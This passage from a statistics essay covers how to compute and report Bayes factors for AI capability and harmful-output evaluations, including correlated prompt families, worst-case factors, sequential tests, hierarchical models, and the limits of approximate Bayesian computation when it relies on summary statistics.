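A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within it. Suppose the 520 prompts form 26 families of 20, with a correlation of 0.1. The correction leaves 179 effective prompts. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the evidence for H0 then falls from nearly 14 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1.

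Kaur describes this correction as a rough one and recommends a beta-binomial model, which treats the families explicitly. In this model, each family has its own hidden harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1). The distribution has an average of *p*, which is 1% under H1 and 0.5% under H0. Averaging over the hidden rate gives an exact formula for a clean family:

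$$P(\text{no harm in } m \text{ prompts})=\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j},\qquad a=\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho},\quad b=\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

In the example, each clean family gives a Bayes factor of 0.947, and 26 of them together give 0.24, or about 4.1 to 1 in favour of H0. The rough correction understated the evidence for H0 here, but the evidence is still less than a third of what an evaluator would report by treating the prompts as independent.

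Published results often omit the information needed for this calculation. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

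### Seven successes in ten attempts

So far, each hypothesis has had a single rate or a single average rate. A capability threshold usually covers a range of rates, and the Bayes factor can then depend heavily on how the evaluator weights that range.

Suppose that a model solves 7 of 10 independent tasks. Let H1 be that its success rate *θ* is above 50%, with all rates from 50% to 100% equally plausible. For a particular *θ*, the probability of exactly seven successes is 120*θ*<sup>7</sup>(1 − *θ*)<sup>3</sup>, where 120 is the number of ways to choose which seven tasks succeed. The average under H1 is

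$$2\int_{0.5}^{1}120\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta=\frac{2}{11}\times\frac{1816}{2048}\approx 0.161$$

The 2 in front is the density of a uniform distribution on an interval of length one half. Now consider three versions of H0, all of which describe a model below the threshold or right at it:

| Success rates under H0 | Probability of 7 in 10 under H0 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10% | 0.0000011 | about 142,000 |
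| Uniform from 0 to 50% | 0.021 | 7.8 |
| Exactly 50% | 0.117 | 1.4 |

The data and H1 are the same in every row. The factor of 142,000 arises because a model that succeeds at most 10% of the time would almost never solve seven tasks out of ten. It correctly compares H1 with very weak models, but it leaves out success rates between 10% and 50%. A model with a 40% success rate would solve exactly seven tasks about 4% of the time, but it belongs to neither hypothesis in the first row. An evaluator who reported 142,000 as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold would have ruled out the most plausible alternative before looking at the data.

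The prior within H1 also affects the Bayes factor. Suppose the evaluator expects any model above the threshold to succeed at least 90% of the time, with rates from 90% to 100% equally plausible. Against an H0 that is uniform from 0 to 50%, seven successes and three failures now give a Bayes factor of 0.82. This slightly favours H0, because three failures are unlikely for a model that succeeds at least 90% of the time.

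### Reporting the worst case

One response to this problem is to report how far the Bayes factor could fall under a critic's prior. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, propose this for political scientists who weigh evidence in case studies. They calculate one factor with uniform weights on both sides of 50%, and another with all of the rival hypothesis's weight at exactly 50%. The second is the smallest factor that any weighting of the rival's rates can give when at least half of the observations favour H1. A researcher can also make the factor as large as they like by moving the rival's weight towards a rate of zero, which is how the first row of the table reached 142,000.

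López and colleagues set the rival aside only if the uniform factor is at least 20 and the worst-case factor is above 1. Seven successes in ten give a uniform factor of 7.8 and a worst-case factor of 1.4, so they don't meet the first condition. Fourteen successes in twenty, the same success rate with twice the data, give 24.5 and 2.5, which meet both conditions.

A worst-case factor also fixes a weakness of ordinary calibrated Bayes factors, whose 1/*K* limit on misleading reports can fail for individual models near the threshold. To compute it, the evaluator always divides by the largest probability that any rate in H0 gives to the observed result. The reported factor is therefore no larger than the factor computed against any single rate in H0, which averages 1 when that rate is the true one. The 1/*K* limit then holds for every model below the threshold.

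To claim safety, the evaluator has to do the reverse and give H1 the benefit of the doubt. In the earlier example with two attempts, two failures favoured H0 by 6.9 to 1. But a capable model with a 60% success rate would fail twice 16% of the time, which is above the limit of 1/6.9, or about 14.5%. Using only the 60% rate for H1 reduces the factor for H0 to 3.7 and raises the limit to 27%, so the 16% is within it.

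The same method works for a run with no harmful outputs. Suppose H1 is a harm rate of at least 1%, and under H0 the rate is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1%. The evidence for H0 is weakest against a rate of exactly 1%, and even then 520 clean trials favour H0 by about 36 to 1. If the threshold is 0.1% instead, the same trials favour H0 by only 1.3 to 1 in the worst case.

Safety engineers have used a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, for nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that when tests produce few or no failures, conclusions depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. The assessor therefore specifies only the part of the prior they can defend. The method then updates every prior consistent with that part and reports the worst resulting probability,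 as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes.

Worst-case reporting has limits. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no single prior is the worst for every question. Assessors who find the worst prior for one quantity, such as the expected failure rate, and reuse it for another will be unjustifiably optimistic. Evaluators also still have to defend one of the two priors, because taking the worst case for both at once isn't useful. López and colleagues point out that if a critic may also choose the weights within H1, they can put them so close to 100% that a single failure reduces the factor almost to zero.

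### Tests for the absence of a capability

Some statisticians would avoid the problem by not using Bayes factors. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats a safety claim as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses the highest acceptable success rate, runs *n* trials, and checks whether the result would be improbable if the model's true success rate were at or above that limit. The paper reports that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the negative findings that their policy claims implied.

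If the rate is exactly *ε*, the probability of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is the p-value of the test. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the matching upper limit on the true rate as 1 − *α*<sup>1/*n*</sup>, where *α* is the error probability the evaluator will tolerate. With 520 trials and no successes, the limit at *α* = 5% is 0.57%.

This approach needs neither a prior nor *q*<sub>0</sub>, which helps when nobody knows how often safe models would fail the test. The p-value is the numerator of the clean-run Bayes factor. The denominator cannot exceed 1, so the Bayes factor cannot be smaller than the p-value. For 520 clean trials and a harmful-output rate of 1%, the p-value is 0.0054, so the evidence for H0 is at most 186 to 1. Treating the p-value as a measure of evidence amounts to assuming this best case, in which safe models never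 produce harmful output. If they do so 0.5% of the time, the evidence is nearly 14 to 1.

A test also cannot show what a clean record implies for later use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published evaluation of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on a task with four milestones. Testers had started each model ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, and all 40 runs had failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. They found a limit of 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that an agent's chances are no better in deployment than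 from the prepared states, which the tests cannot verify.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They found that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Their method builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes. The evaluator picks a rate for each hypothesis, then multiplies the likelihood ratio by *q*<sub>1</sub>/*q*<sub>0</sub> after each success and by (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>) after each failure. The evaluator stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. If the evaluator allows a 5% chance of each kind of error, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19.

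With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, an unbroken clean run reaches the lower boundary after 585 trials. Each harmful output doubles the ratio, and offsetting that takes another 138 clean trials. The running ratio is the Bayes factor for these two rates, so this test is a Bayes factor with a stopping rule and needs *q*<sub>0</sub> just as much.

Evaluators who check results as they arrive need a guarantee that holds whenever they stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes, which are running measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 under every model that H0 allows, no matter when the auditor stops. If H0 is true, the chance that an e-process ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, even if the auditor checks it after every trial and stops when it is highest. The worst-case Bayes factor for H1 is an e-process if the evaluator always divides by the largest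 probability under H0, so an evaluator could report it partway through a costly evaluation without losing the guarantee.

Passing a test still supports only a limited claim. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses automated driving, notes that a sequential test limits the chance that a bad system passes but doesn't show how good a passing system is.

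### Estimating the success rate instead

Another option is to estimate the success rate and report the uncertainty. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework for this, developed at AISI. They give the example of a developer who starts to worry when a model answers more than 25% of a benchmark correctly. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous makes little sense when either score could be due to luck. They recommend calculating a posterior distribution for the true rate and checking whether an interval containing, say, 95% of that distribution lies above or below the threshold.

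For seven successes in ten attempts, with all success rates from 0 to 100% equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 89%. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes 50%. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds 50% is 89%, the same probability that a Bayes factor of 7.8 gives when the prior odds are even. The two methods agree because they use the same likelihood and prior. The interval method covers every possible rate, so an evaluator cannot accidentally leave a gap between the hypotheses. It also estimates how capable the model is, which a Bayes factor does not.

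An interval is usually the better report if the threshold is itself a success rate on tasks like those in the test, but it is less useful when the threshold concerns something the test only approximates. Under a uniform prior, twelve successes in twelve runs on AISI's Zero Energy network would give a 95% posterior probability that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate there is above 79%. But that figure does not measure how often models below OpenAI's Critical threshold could do the same. To connect the score to the threshold, an evaluator still has to compare the score's probability under H1 with its probability under H0.

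HiBayES is also useful for grouped data. Its hierarchical models give each task or subject area its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. Results on one task then inform the estimates for others, which helps when each task has only a few runs. Luettgau and colleagues tested four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants that use tools. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model with a separate success rate for each task predicted the data better than an otherwise similar model without task-specific rates.

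Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those that ignore the grouping give biased estimates, which can create apparent differences between models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, also favours explicit statistical models, partly because they can estimate each question's difficulty.

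*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating on how many prompts a model's success rate exceeds a chosen level. The method models each prompt separately and uses the results to choose which prompt to run next. On two benchmarks for AI agents, it needed 43–44% fewer runs than spreading the runs evenly across prompts. It saved few runs on a benchmark of harmful requests, where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt.

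### Complicated evaluations with a usable likelihood

Hierarchical models show that an evaluation can be complicated and still have a likelihood that a computer can calculate. Suppose that a model solves task *j* in *k<sub>j</sub>* of *n<sub>j</sub>* attempts, and that each of *J* tasks has a hidden success rate *θ<sub>j</sub>* drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The marginal likelihood is

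$$p(k_1,\dots,k_J\mid H)=\int\!\!\int \prod_{j=1}^{J}\left[\int_0^1 \text{Bin}(k_j\mid n_j,\theta_j)\,\text{Beta}(\theta_j\mid a,b)\,d\theta_j\right]p(a,b\mid H)\,da\,db$$

where Bin is the binomial probability of *k<sub>j</sub>* successes and Beta is the beta density. With 165 tasks, this looks like an integral over 167 unknown quantities. But each integral in the brackets has an exact formula, and only *a* and *b* remain. A computer can evaluate what is left on a grid of values. Doing so once with H1's prior for *a* and *b* and once with H0's gives the Bayes factor, without a single simulated evaluation. For models with more layers, statisticians have general methods such as bridge sampling.

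Hidden quantities can also represent causes that several results share. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which an agent either can pass every milestone or fails them all. If it can pass them in 10% of runs, it passes two in a row 10% of the time, whereas multiplying the separate success rates would give 1%. The evaluator can write down the correct likelihood just as easily by including the hidden state and summing over its two values. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly separate the variation between repeated runs of one task from the variation between tasks.

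Even the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated corporate network has a usable likelihood if the evaluator accepts a coarse enough description of it. Suppose that an agent must complete the steps in order and that *p<sub>i</sub>* is its chance of getting past step *i*. An attempt that ends after step 22 then has probability

$$p_1\,p_2\cdots p_{22}\,(1-p_{23})$$

and the evaluator can average this over the values of *p<sub>i</sub>* that each hypothesis allows. The formula leaves out dead ends, retries and the computing budget. If an agent that wastes half its budget on step 5 is more likely to run out at step 23, the chance of passing step 23 depends on the history, and the simple product is wrong. The evaluator could add the remaining budget as another hidden quantity, and then the number of retries, but each addition multiplies the cases to sum over. Simulation becomes worthwhile when the details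 that affect the score are too numerous to sum over but still easy to generate.

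## Equal totals, different results: approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) counts the simulated evaluations that come close to the real one on a few summary statistics. Those statistics can discard the evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses, and more computation does not recover it.

### The algorithm

Didelot, Everitt and colleagues (2011), in *Likelihood-free estimation of model evidence*, describe the basic procedure for comparing two hypotheses:

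1. Pick one of the hypotheses at random, each with probability one half.
2. Draw values for its unknown quantities from its prior.
3. Simulate a complete data set using those values.
4. Calculate the summary statistics of the simulated data. Keep the draw if they are close enough to the observed ones, and otherwise discard it.
5. After many repetitions, divide the number of kept draws from one hypothesis by the number from the other.

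The share of a hypothesis's simulations that remain after step 4 estimates how probable a result like the observed one is under that hypothesis. The ratio of the two hypotheses' counts therefore estimates the Bayes factor.

Step 4 depends on a distance and a tolerance. The distance combines the differences between simulated and observed summaries into one number. If one summary runs from 0 to 32 steps and another counts millions of words of output, the second will dominate the distance unless the analyst rescales the summaries. The tolerance is the largest distance at which the analyst still keeps a draw. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (Marin, Pudlo and colleagues, 2015) explains that analysts usually set the tolerance by deciding how many draws to keep, such as the nearest 1%.

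The tolerance has to be small enough to exclude poor matches but large enough to keep enough draws for a reliable count. Didelot and colleagues tried four tolerances on a problem with a known answer, using 30,000 simulated data sets each time. The estimates improved as the tolerance fell from 0.1 to 0.05, then got worse at 0.025 because so few draws were kept. With more simulations, a smaller tolerance would have been better.

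Adding summary statistics makes close matches rarer. Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, cites a result that the mean squared error of an ABC estimate shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−4/(*q*+4)</sup>, where *N* is the number of simulations and *q* the number of summaries. Cutting that error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many simulations with one summary, and about 3,200 times as many with ten.

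Uninformative summaries make ABC choose the wrong model more often. Marin and colleagues used ABC to infer which of three distributions had produced a set of 20 observations. Even exact calculation would pick the wrong one about 25% of the time. With three well-chosen summaries, ABC was wrong 28% of the time. Adding two columns of random noise raised this to 37%, and adding four raised it to 47%. Analysts therefore have good reason to use few summaries, and an evaluator may be tempted to use only the total score.

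### Four task families

Suppose an evaluation has four families of tasks, with five attempts at each. Under hypothesis A, the model has a single success rate for all four families, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Under hypothesis B, each family has its own rate, drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. A and B concern whether the model's ability is even or varies across families, unlike H1 and H0.

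One model scores (5, 5, 0, 0), and another scores (3, 2, 3, 2). Both have solved 10 tasks out of 20.

Under B, a family with a uniform success rate is equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 5. Every set of four scores therefore has probability (1/6)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 1,296. Under A, the probability of scores *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>4</sub> that add up to 10 is

$$p(k\mid A)=\prod_{i=1}^{4}\binom{5}{k_i}\int_0^1\theta^{10}(1-\theta)^{10}\,d\theta=\frac{\prod_i\binom{5}{k_i}}{3{,}879{,}876}$$

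The product counts the ways of choosing which attempts succeed within each family. It is 1 for (5, 5, 0, 0), because there is only one way to pass all five attempts in a family, and only one way to pass none. It is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 for (3, 2, 3, 2).

A makes all 21 possible totals equally probable, so a total of 10 has probability 1/21. Under B, 146 of the 1,296 sets of scores add up to 10.

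| What the evaluator uses | Probability under A | Probability under B | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (5, 5, 0, 0) | 0.00000026 | 0.00077 | 2,994 for B |
| Scores (3, 2, 3, 2) | 0.0026 | 0.00077 | 3.3 for A |
| Total of 10 | 0.048 | 0.113 | 2.4 for B |

Using only the total gives the same weak preference for B in both cases. This loses nearly all of the evidence in (5, 5, 0, 0) and favours the wrong hypothesis for (3, 2, 3, 2).

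An ABC run would not reveal this. In a million simulations under each hypothesis, about 47,600 from A and 112,700 from B would have a total of exactly 10, giving a precise estimate of 2.4 for the ratio of B to A. Accepting totals of 9 and 11 as well would only lower it to 2.3. Matching all four scores would use all the evidence, but for (5, 5, 0, 0) the evaluator could expect about 770 matches from B and probably none from A. Estimating a ratio from the full data would therefore take many more simulations than estimating one from the total, even in this small example.

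The difference matters when harm requires every stage of a project to succeed. Suppose each of the four families is one stage and the model gets one attempt at each. An evaluator who assumes A would estimate that any model with a total of 10 has a 7.9% chance of passing all four stages. With a separate rate for each family, the estimate for the model that scored (5, 5, 0, 0) is 1.5%.

Relying on the total can also understate a danger. If a user can already carry out the last two stages and needs help only with the first two, the model with scores of (5, 5, 0, 0) has an estimated 73% chance of passing both. Assuming A would lower that estimate to 26%.

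### The evidence outside the summary

The gap between the two Bayes factors has an exact formula. Write *x* for the full data and *s* for a summary calculated from them. The probability of the data under a hypothesis is the probability of the summary times the probability of the data given that summary. Dividing this product for B by the same product for A gives

$$\frac{p(x\mid B)}{p(x\mid A)}=\frac{p(s\mid B)}{p(s\mid A)}\times\frac{p(x\mid s,B)}{p(x\mid s,A)}$$

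ABC estimates only the first ratio on the right, which is 2.366 in the example. Given a total of 10, the scores (5, 5, 0, 0) have probability 1/146 under B and 1/184,756 under A, so the second ratio is about 1,265. Multiplying the two gives 2,994. *Bayesian model comparison with un-normalised likelihoods* (2015) likewise notes that ABC with a summary estimates the marginal likelihood of the summary, not of the data.

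Using a statistic that is sufficient under one model may not avoid the problem. *Considerate Approaches to Achieving Sufficiency for ABC model selection* (2011) explains that a statistic is sufficient for a parameter if, once the statistic's value is known, the probability of the data no longer depends on the parameter. Under A, the total is sufficient for the success rate, because once we know that 10 of the 20 attempts succeeded, knowing which 10 adds nothing about the rate. Under B, the total is not sufficient, because it doesn't show how the successes were distributed across families.

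Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, showed that the problem remains even when a summary is sufficient within both models. Call the models M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub>. Because *s* is sufficient within each, the likelihood splits into two parts:

$$p(x\mid\theta_i,M_i)=g_i(x)\,p(s\mid\theta_i,M_i)$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the probability of the full data given the summary, and it does not involve *θ<sub>i</sub>*. It can therefore come outside the integral for the marginal likelihood:

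$$p(x\mid M_i)=g_i(x)\int p(s\mid\theta_i,M_i)\,p(\theta_i\mid M_i)\,d\theta_i=g_i(x)\,p(s\mid M_i)$$

Dividing the result for M<sub>1</sub> by the result for M<sub>2</sub> gives

$$B_{12}(x)=\frac{g_1(x)}{g_2(x)}\,B_{12}(s)$$

The full Bayes factor is the summary's Bayes factor times *g*<sub>1</sub>/*g*<sub>2</sub>. When an analyst estimates a parameter within one model, *g<sub>i</sub>* is constant and cancels, so the summary only needs to be sufficient within that model. But *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> usually differ, so their ratio remains when the analyst compares models. A summary that is ideal for estimating a success rate may therefore be useless for deciding between two explanations of the successes.

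Robert and colleagues knew of few exceptions. One is Gibbs random fields, which describe sites that influence their neighbours, such as the pixels of an image. For these, the analyst can combine the models' sufficient statistics into one list for which *g*<sub>1</sub> = *g*<sub>2</sub>.

### Poisson and geometric counts

Robert and colleagues illustrated the problem with *n* counts that follow either a Poisson or a geometric distribution, which could be the number of errors an agent makes in each of *n* runs. A Poisson distribution fits errors that occur independently at a steady rate. In a geometric distribution, each error has the same chance of being followed by another, which produces more runs without errors and more runs with many. The sum of the counts, *S*, is sufficient within each model.

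Given *S*, the two models distribute the errors among the runs differently. Under the Poisson model, each error is equally likely to fall in any run. Under the geometric model, every possible list of counts with that sum is equally probable. This gives

$$g_1(x)=\frac{S!}{n^S\prod_i x_i!},\qquad g_2(x)=\frac{1}{\binom{n+S-1}{S}}$$

Four errors in four runs could be spread evenly, as (1, 1, 1, 1), or all fall in one run, as (4, 0, 0, 0). The ratio *g*<sub>1</sub>/*g*<sub>2</sub> is 3.3 for the even counts and 0.14 for the uneven ones. With the priors that Robert and colleagues used, the sum alone favours the Poisson model by 1.47 to 1 in both cases. The full data favour the Poisson model by 4.8 to 1 for the even counts and the geometric model by 5 to 1 for the uneven ones.

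More data do not help the summary. The priors are an exponential distribution with mean 1 for the Poisson mean and a uniform distribution for the geometric model's chance of another error. The Bayes factor for the Poisson model, based on the sum, is then

$$B_{12}(S)=\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{S}\frac{(S+n)(S+n+1)}{n(n+1)}$$

As *n* grows, *S*/*n* approaches the true mean *m*. The first part approaches *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> and the second approaches (*m* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, so

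$$B_{12}(S)\to(m+1)^2e^{-m}$$

The limit in the published paper has an extra division by *m* because of an algebraic error in one marginal likelihood. The published and corrected limits are both 1.47 at *m* = 1, but at *m* = 2 the corrected limit is 1.22 and the published one is 0.61. The error does not affect the paper's conclusion, because the corrected limit is still finite and above zero. A Bayes factor that identified the right model would grow without bound or shrink to zero.

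The limit is 1.47 at *m* = 1 whether the counts are Poisson or geometric. With enough runs, the sum determines the mean almost exactly, but both models can produce any mean, so the limit depends only on the prior density each model places on that mean. This density is *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> under the exponential prior and 1/(*m* + 1)<sup>2</sup> under the uniform prior, and the limit is the first divided by the second. By contrast, the full-data Bayes factor typically grows by about 8% with each further count if the counts are Poisson with mean 1.

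The four-family example behaves the same way. If an evaluator made thousands of attempts per family and half succeeded overall, the total would favour B by about 2.7 to 1, hardly more than with five attempts per family.

A smaller tolerance does not help either. *Why approximate Bayesian computational (ABC) methods cannot handle model choice problems* (Robert, Marin and Pillai, 2011) compares two time-series models, one in which each value depends on one earlier random shock and one in which it depends on two. For data simulated with two shocks, the ABC estimate held steady at about 2.3 as the tolerance shrank, but the true Bayes factor was 17.7. For data simulated with one shock, ABC gave 0.25 and the true value was 0.004. ABC favoured the right model both times but greatly understated the evidence, and an evaluator who checked only whether the estimate had stabilised would have missed the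 error.

### Repairing the summary

Didelot and colleagues fixed the problem for the Poisson and geometric case by adding a second summary, the sum of log *x<sub>i</sub>*! over all the counts. The ratio *g*<sub>1</sub>/*g*<sub>2</sub> depends on the data only through this sum and *S*, so the two together are sufficient for comparing the models, and ABC can then approach the full Bayes factor.

Their general method is to build a larger model that contains both candidates as special cases. Any statistic that is sufficient within the larger model is also sufficient for comparing the two. This works well for exponential families, a class of distributions whose likelihood has the form

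$$p(x\mid\theta_i,M_i)\propto\exp\{s_i(x)^{\mathsf T}\theta_i+t_i(x)\}$$

The statistics *s<sub>i</sub>* are enough for estimating *θ<sub>i</sub>* because the term *t<sub>i</sub>* does not involve that parameter. Comparing models also requires *t<sub>i</sub>*, and *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> together are enough for the comparison.

In the four-family example, the missing summary is the product of the four binomial coefficients, which is 1 for (5, 5, 0, 0) and 10,000 for (3, 2, 3, 2). Matching simulations on both the total and this product gives the same Bayes factors as the full data: 2,994 in favor of B for (5, 5, 0, 0) and 3.3 in favor of A for (3, 2, 3, 2).

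The number of families with no successes would have worked less well as the extra summary, though it is a more obvious choice. For (5, 5, 0, 0), the case that prompted the addition, it recovers the full-data factor of 2,994. For (3, 2, 3, 2), it gives a factor of 1.2 in favour of B, when the full data favour A by 3.3 to 1.

Robert and colleagues accept the mathematics of the repair but doubt its practical value. For most complicated models, no short list of statistics is sufficient even within the model. Prangle adds that exponential families generally have likelihoods that analysts can calculate, so they have little need of ABC. Nobody knows how to construct the repair for the models that need it most.

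Ruli (2018), in *On Model Selection with Summary Statistics*, tries to get around the missing factor. For any value of *θ*, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)}$$

If *s* is sufficient within the model, ABC can estimate the denominator from *s* alone. The analyst then needs the likelihood of the full data at only one value of *θ*, which Ruli estimates from further simulations. For 50 samples of ten Poisson counts, the results were almost indistinguishable from the exact marginal likelihoods. However, people use summaries because the probability of a full data set is hard to estimate from simulations. Estimating it is manageable for ten independent counts, but may not be for ten long attempts at attacking a network.

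A short sufficient summary always exists for comparing two hypotheses. Prangle reports a proof that the posterior probabilities of the models, calculated from the full data, are sufficient for choosing between them. With two hypotheses, this is one number, equivalent to the Bayes factor. The analyst therefore needs only a good approximation to that number, and can train a classifier on simulated data to provide it, even though the result looks circular because the Bayes factor is what the analyst wants to find.

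### When a summary picks the right hypothesis

A summary can eventually identify the right hypothesis even if it is not sufficient. As data accumulate, a summary such as an average settles near a long-run mean. Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, proved that, under some technical conditions, the summary's Bayes factor converges on the right model if the wrong model cannot produce that mean for any value of its parameters. If both models can produce it, the Bayes factor favours the one with the lower effective dimension, whichever model is true. The effective dimension is roughly the number of parameters that the summary determines. If it is the same for both models, the Bayes factor does not converge on either.

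They demonstrated this with the normal distribution and a Laplace distribution of equal variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. When ABC used the sample's mean, median and variance, the posterior probability of the normal model stayed around 0.5 to 0.6 for large samples, whichever distribution had produced the data, because both distributions can match all three summaries. They then used only the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of an observation from the median. Its long-run value differs between the two distributions, and the posterior probabilities moved towards 0 or 1 as the samples grew.

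In the four-family example, A is the special case of B in which all four rates are equal. Suppose the true rates are 100% in two families and 0% in the other two. The long-run average success rate is 50%, which A can produce, so the total does not meet the condition. The four separate scores do meet it, because A cannot produce different long-run success rates in different families.

If A is true, B can match it by setting its four rates equal. The separate scores still favour A in the long run, because A has one rate to estimate and B has four, but this evidence builds slowly. With 50 attempts per family and exactly 25 successes in each, the full data favour A by only about 95 to 1, whereas five attempts per family were enough to favour B by 2,994 to 1. An evaluator therefore needs far more data to show that a model's ability is even across stages than to show that it is uneven.

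Marin and colleagues also propose a check. The analyst runs ABC under each model separately, simulates new data from the parameter values that ABC keeps, and tests whether the average summaries differ between the models. If they don't, the summaries are unsuitable. In 100 trials with the normal and Laplace distributions, the test found no difference about 95% of the time when the summaries were the mean, median and variance. When the median absolute deviation was added, the test found a difference every time. An evaluator could run this check on simulated results before testing a real AI model.

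Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because it concerns which hypothesis the factor favours as data accumulate without limit, and a costly evaluation may have only ten attempts. In their handbook chapter, Marin and colleagues warn that a summary that picks the right model in the long run can still approximate the full-data probabilities poorly in practice. They do not trust the figures from standard ABC as approximations to those probabilities. Prangle is more optimistic, and thinks ABC can compare models about as reliably as it estimates parameters if the summaries are chosen for model comparison.

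### What an outsider can correctly conclude

All these criticisms are based on comparing the summary's Bayes factor with the one for the full data. But for someone who has only the summary, the summary's Bayes factor is correct. An outsider who learns only that a model solved 10 out of 20 tasks should favour B by 2.4 to 1. Many outside readers of AI evaluations are in this position. Marin and colleagues note that researchers in many fields publish summaries but withhold the raw data, for reasons such as confidentiality and ownership.

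The outsider's factor is also calibrated, as the exact Bayes factor for any summary is. It equals the average of the full-data factors for B over the evaluations from A with that total, which is exactly 2.4. A few of those factors are very large, such as the 2,994 for (5, 5, 0, 0), but most are below 1. The outsider cannot tell which case applies, so the modest factor is correct given what they know. Using only the total therefore loses information, but the factor stays calibrated provided the simulators are right and the tolerance is small enough.

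This defence does not help an evaluator who has the family scores but uses only the total. That evaluator has discarded evidence, and a reader who sees the label "Bayes factor" may assume the number reflects everything the evaluator knew. The report should therefore state which summary the number is based on.

The outsider's calculation also assumes that the developer would have published the same summary whatever the results. Suppose instead that the developer publishes all four family scores when every family has at least one success, and only the total otherwise. A bare total of 10 then means that at least one family had no successes. Of the 146 sets of scores with that total, 78 include a zero, and their combined probability is 0.060 under B and 0.0031 under A. The same published total now favours B by 19 to 1. An outsider who did not know the developer's rule would still report a Bayes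 factor of 2.4.

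## Histories of animal and human populations: ABC checked against likelihoods

Population geneticists developed ABC because they can simulate genetic data far more easily than they can calculate its probability. The DNA of living animals depends on the family tree linking them to common ancestors and on the mutations along its branches. Nobody observed that tree, so the likelihood is a sum over every tree that could have produced the data. To simulate data, a program only has to draw one tree at random and add mutations to it. Robert and colleagues give the example of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that destroys maize. Researchers using ABC concluded that it had arrived in Europe from North America at least three separate times. Biologists had believed that the outbreaks in western Europe spread from central Europe, which the beetle reached first.

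### Two experiments with a likelihood for comparison

For small data sets, geneticists can approximate the likelihood by importance sampling, which draws mostly trees that fit the data and reweights them to correct for the biased selection. Robert and colleagues used this to check ABC on data they had simulated. They included 15 individuals from each of three populations and only five genetic markers, so that the right answer would often be unclear.

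In the first experiment, two populations had separated 60 generations ago, and a third had split off from one of them 30 generations ago. The only unknown parameter was the population size. For each of 100 data sets, Robert and colleagues estimated the probability that the third population came from the first rather than the second, once by importance sampling and once by ABC. The ABC run kept the 500 simulations, out of two million, that were closest to the data on 24 summary statistics. The two sets of probabilities agreed fairly well, and both methods almost always gave the same history the higher probability. ABC's probabilities were somewhat closer to 0.5, as expected, because ABC discards some of the evidence.

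They then repeated the ABC analysis with a smaller set of 15 statistics, which left out, among others, six that estimate the probability that one population's sample came from another. ABC and importance sampling now led to opposite conclusions for 12% of the data sets.

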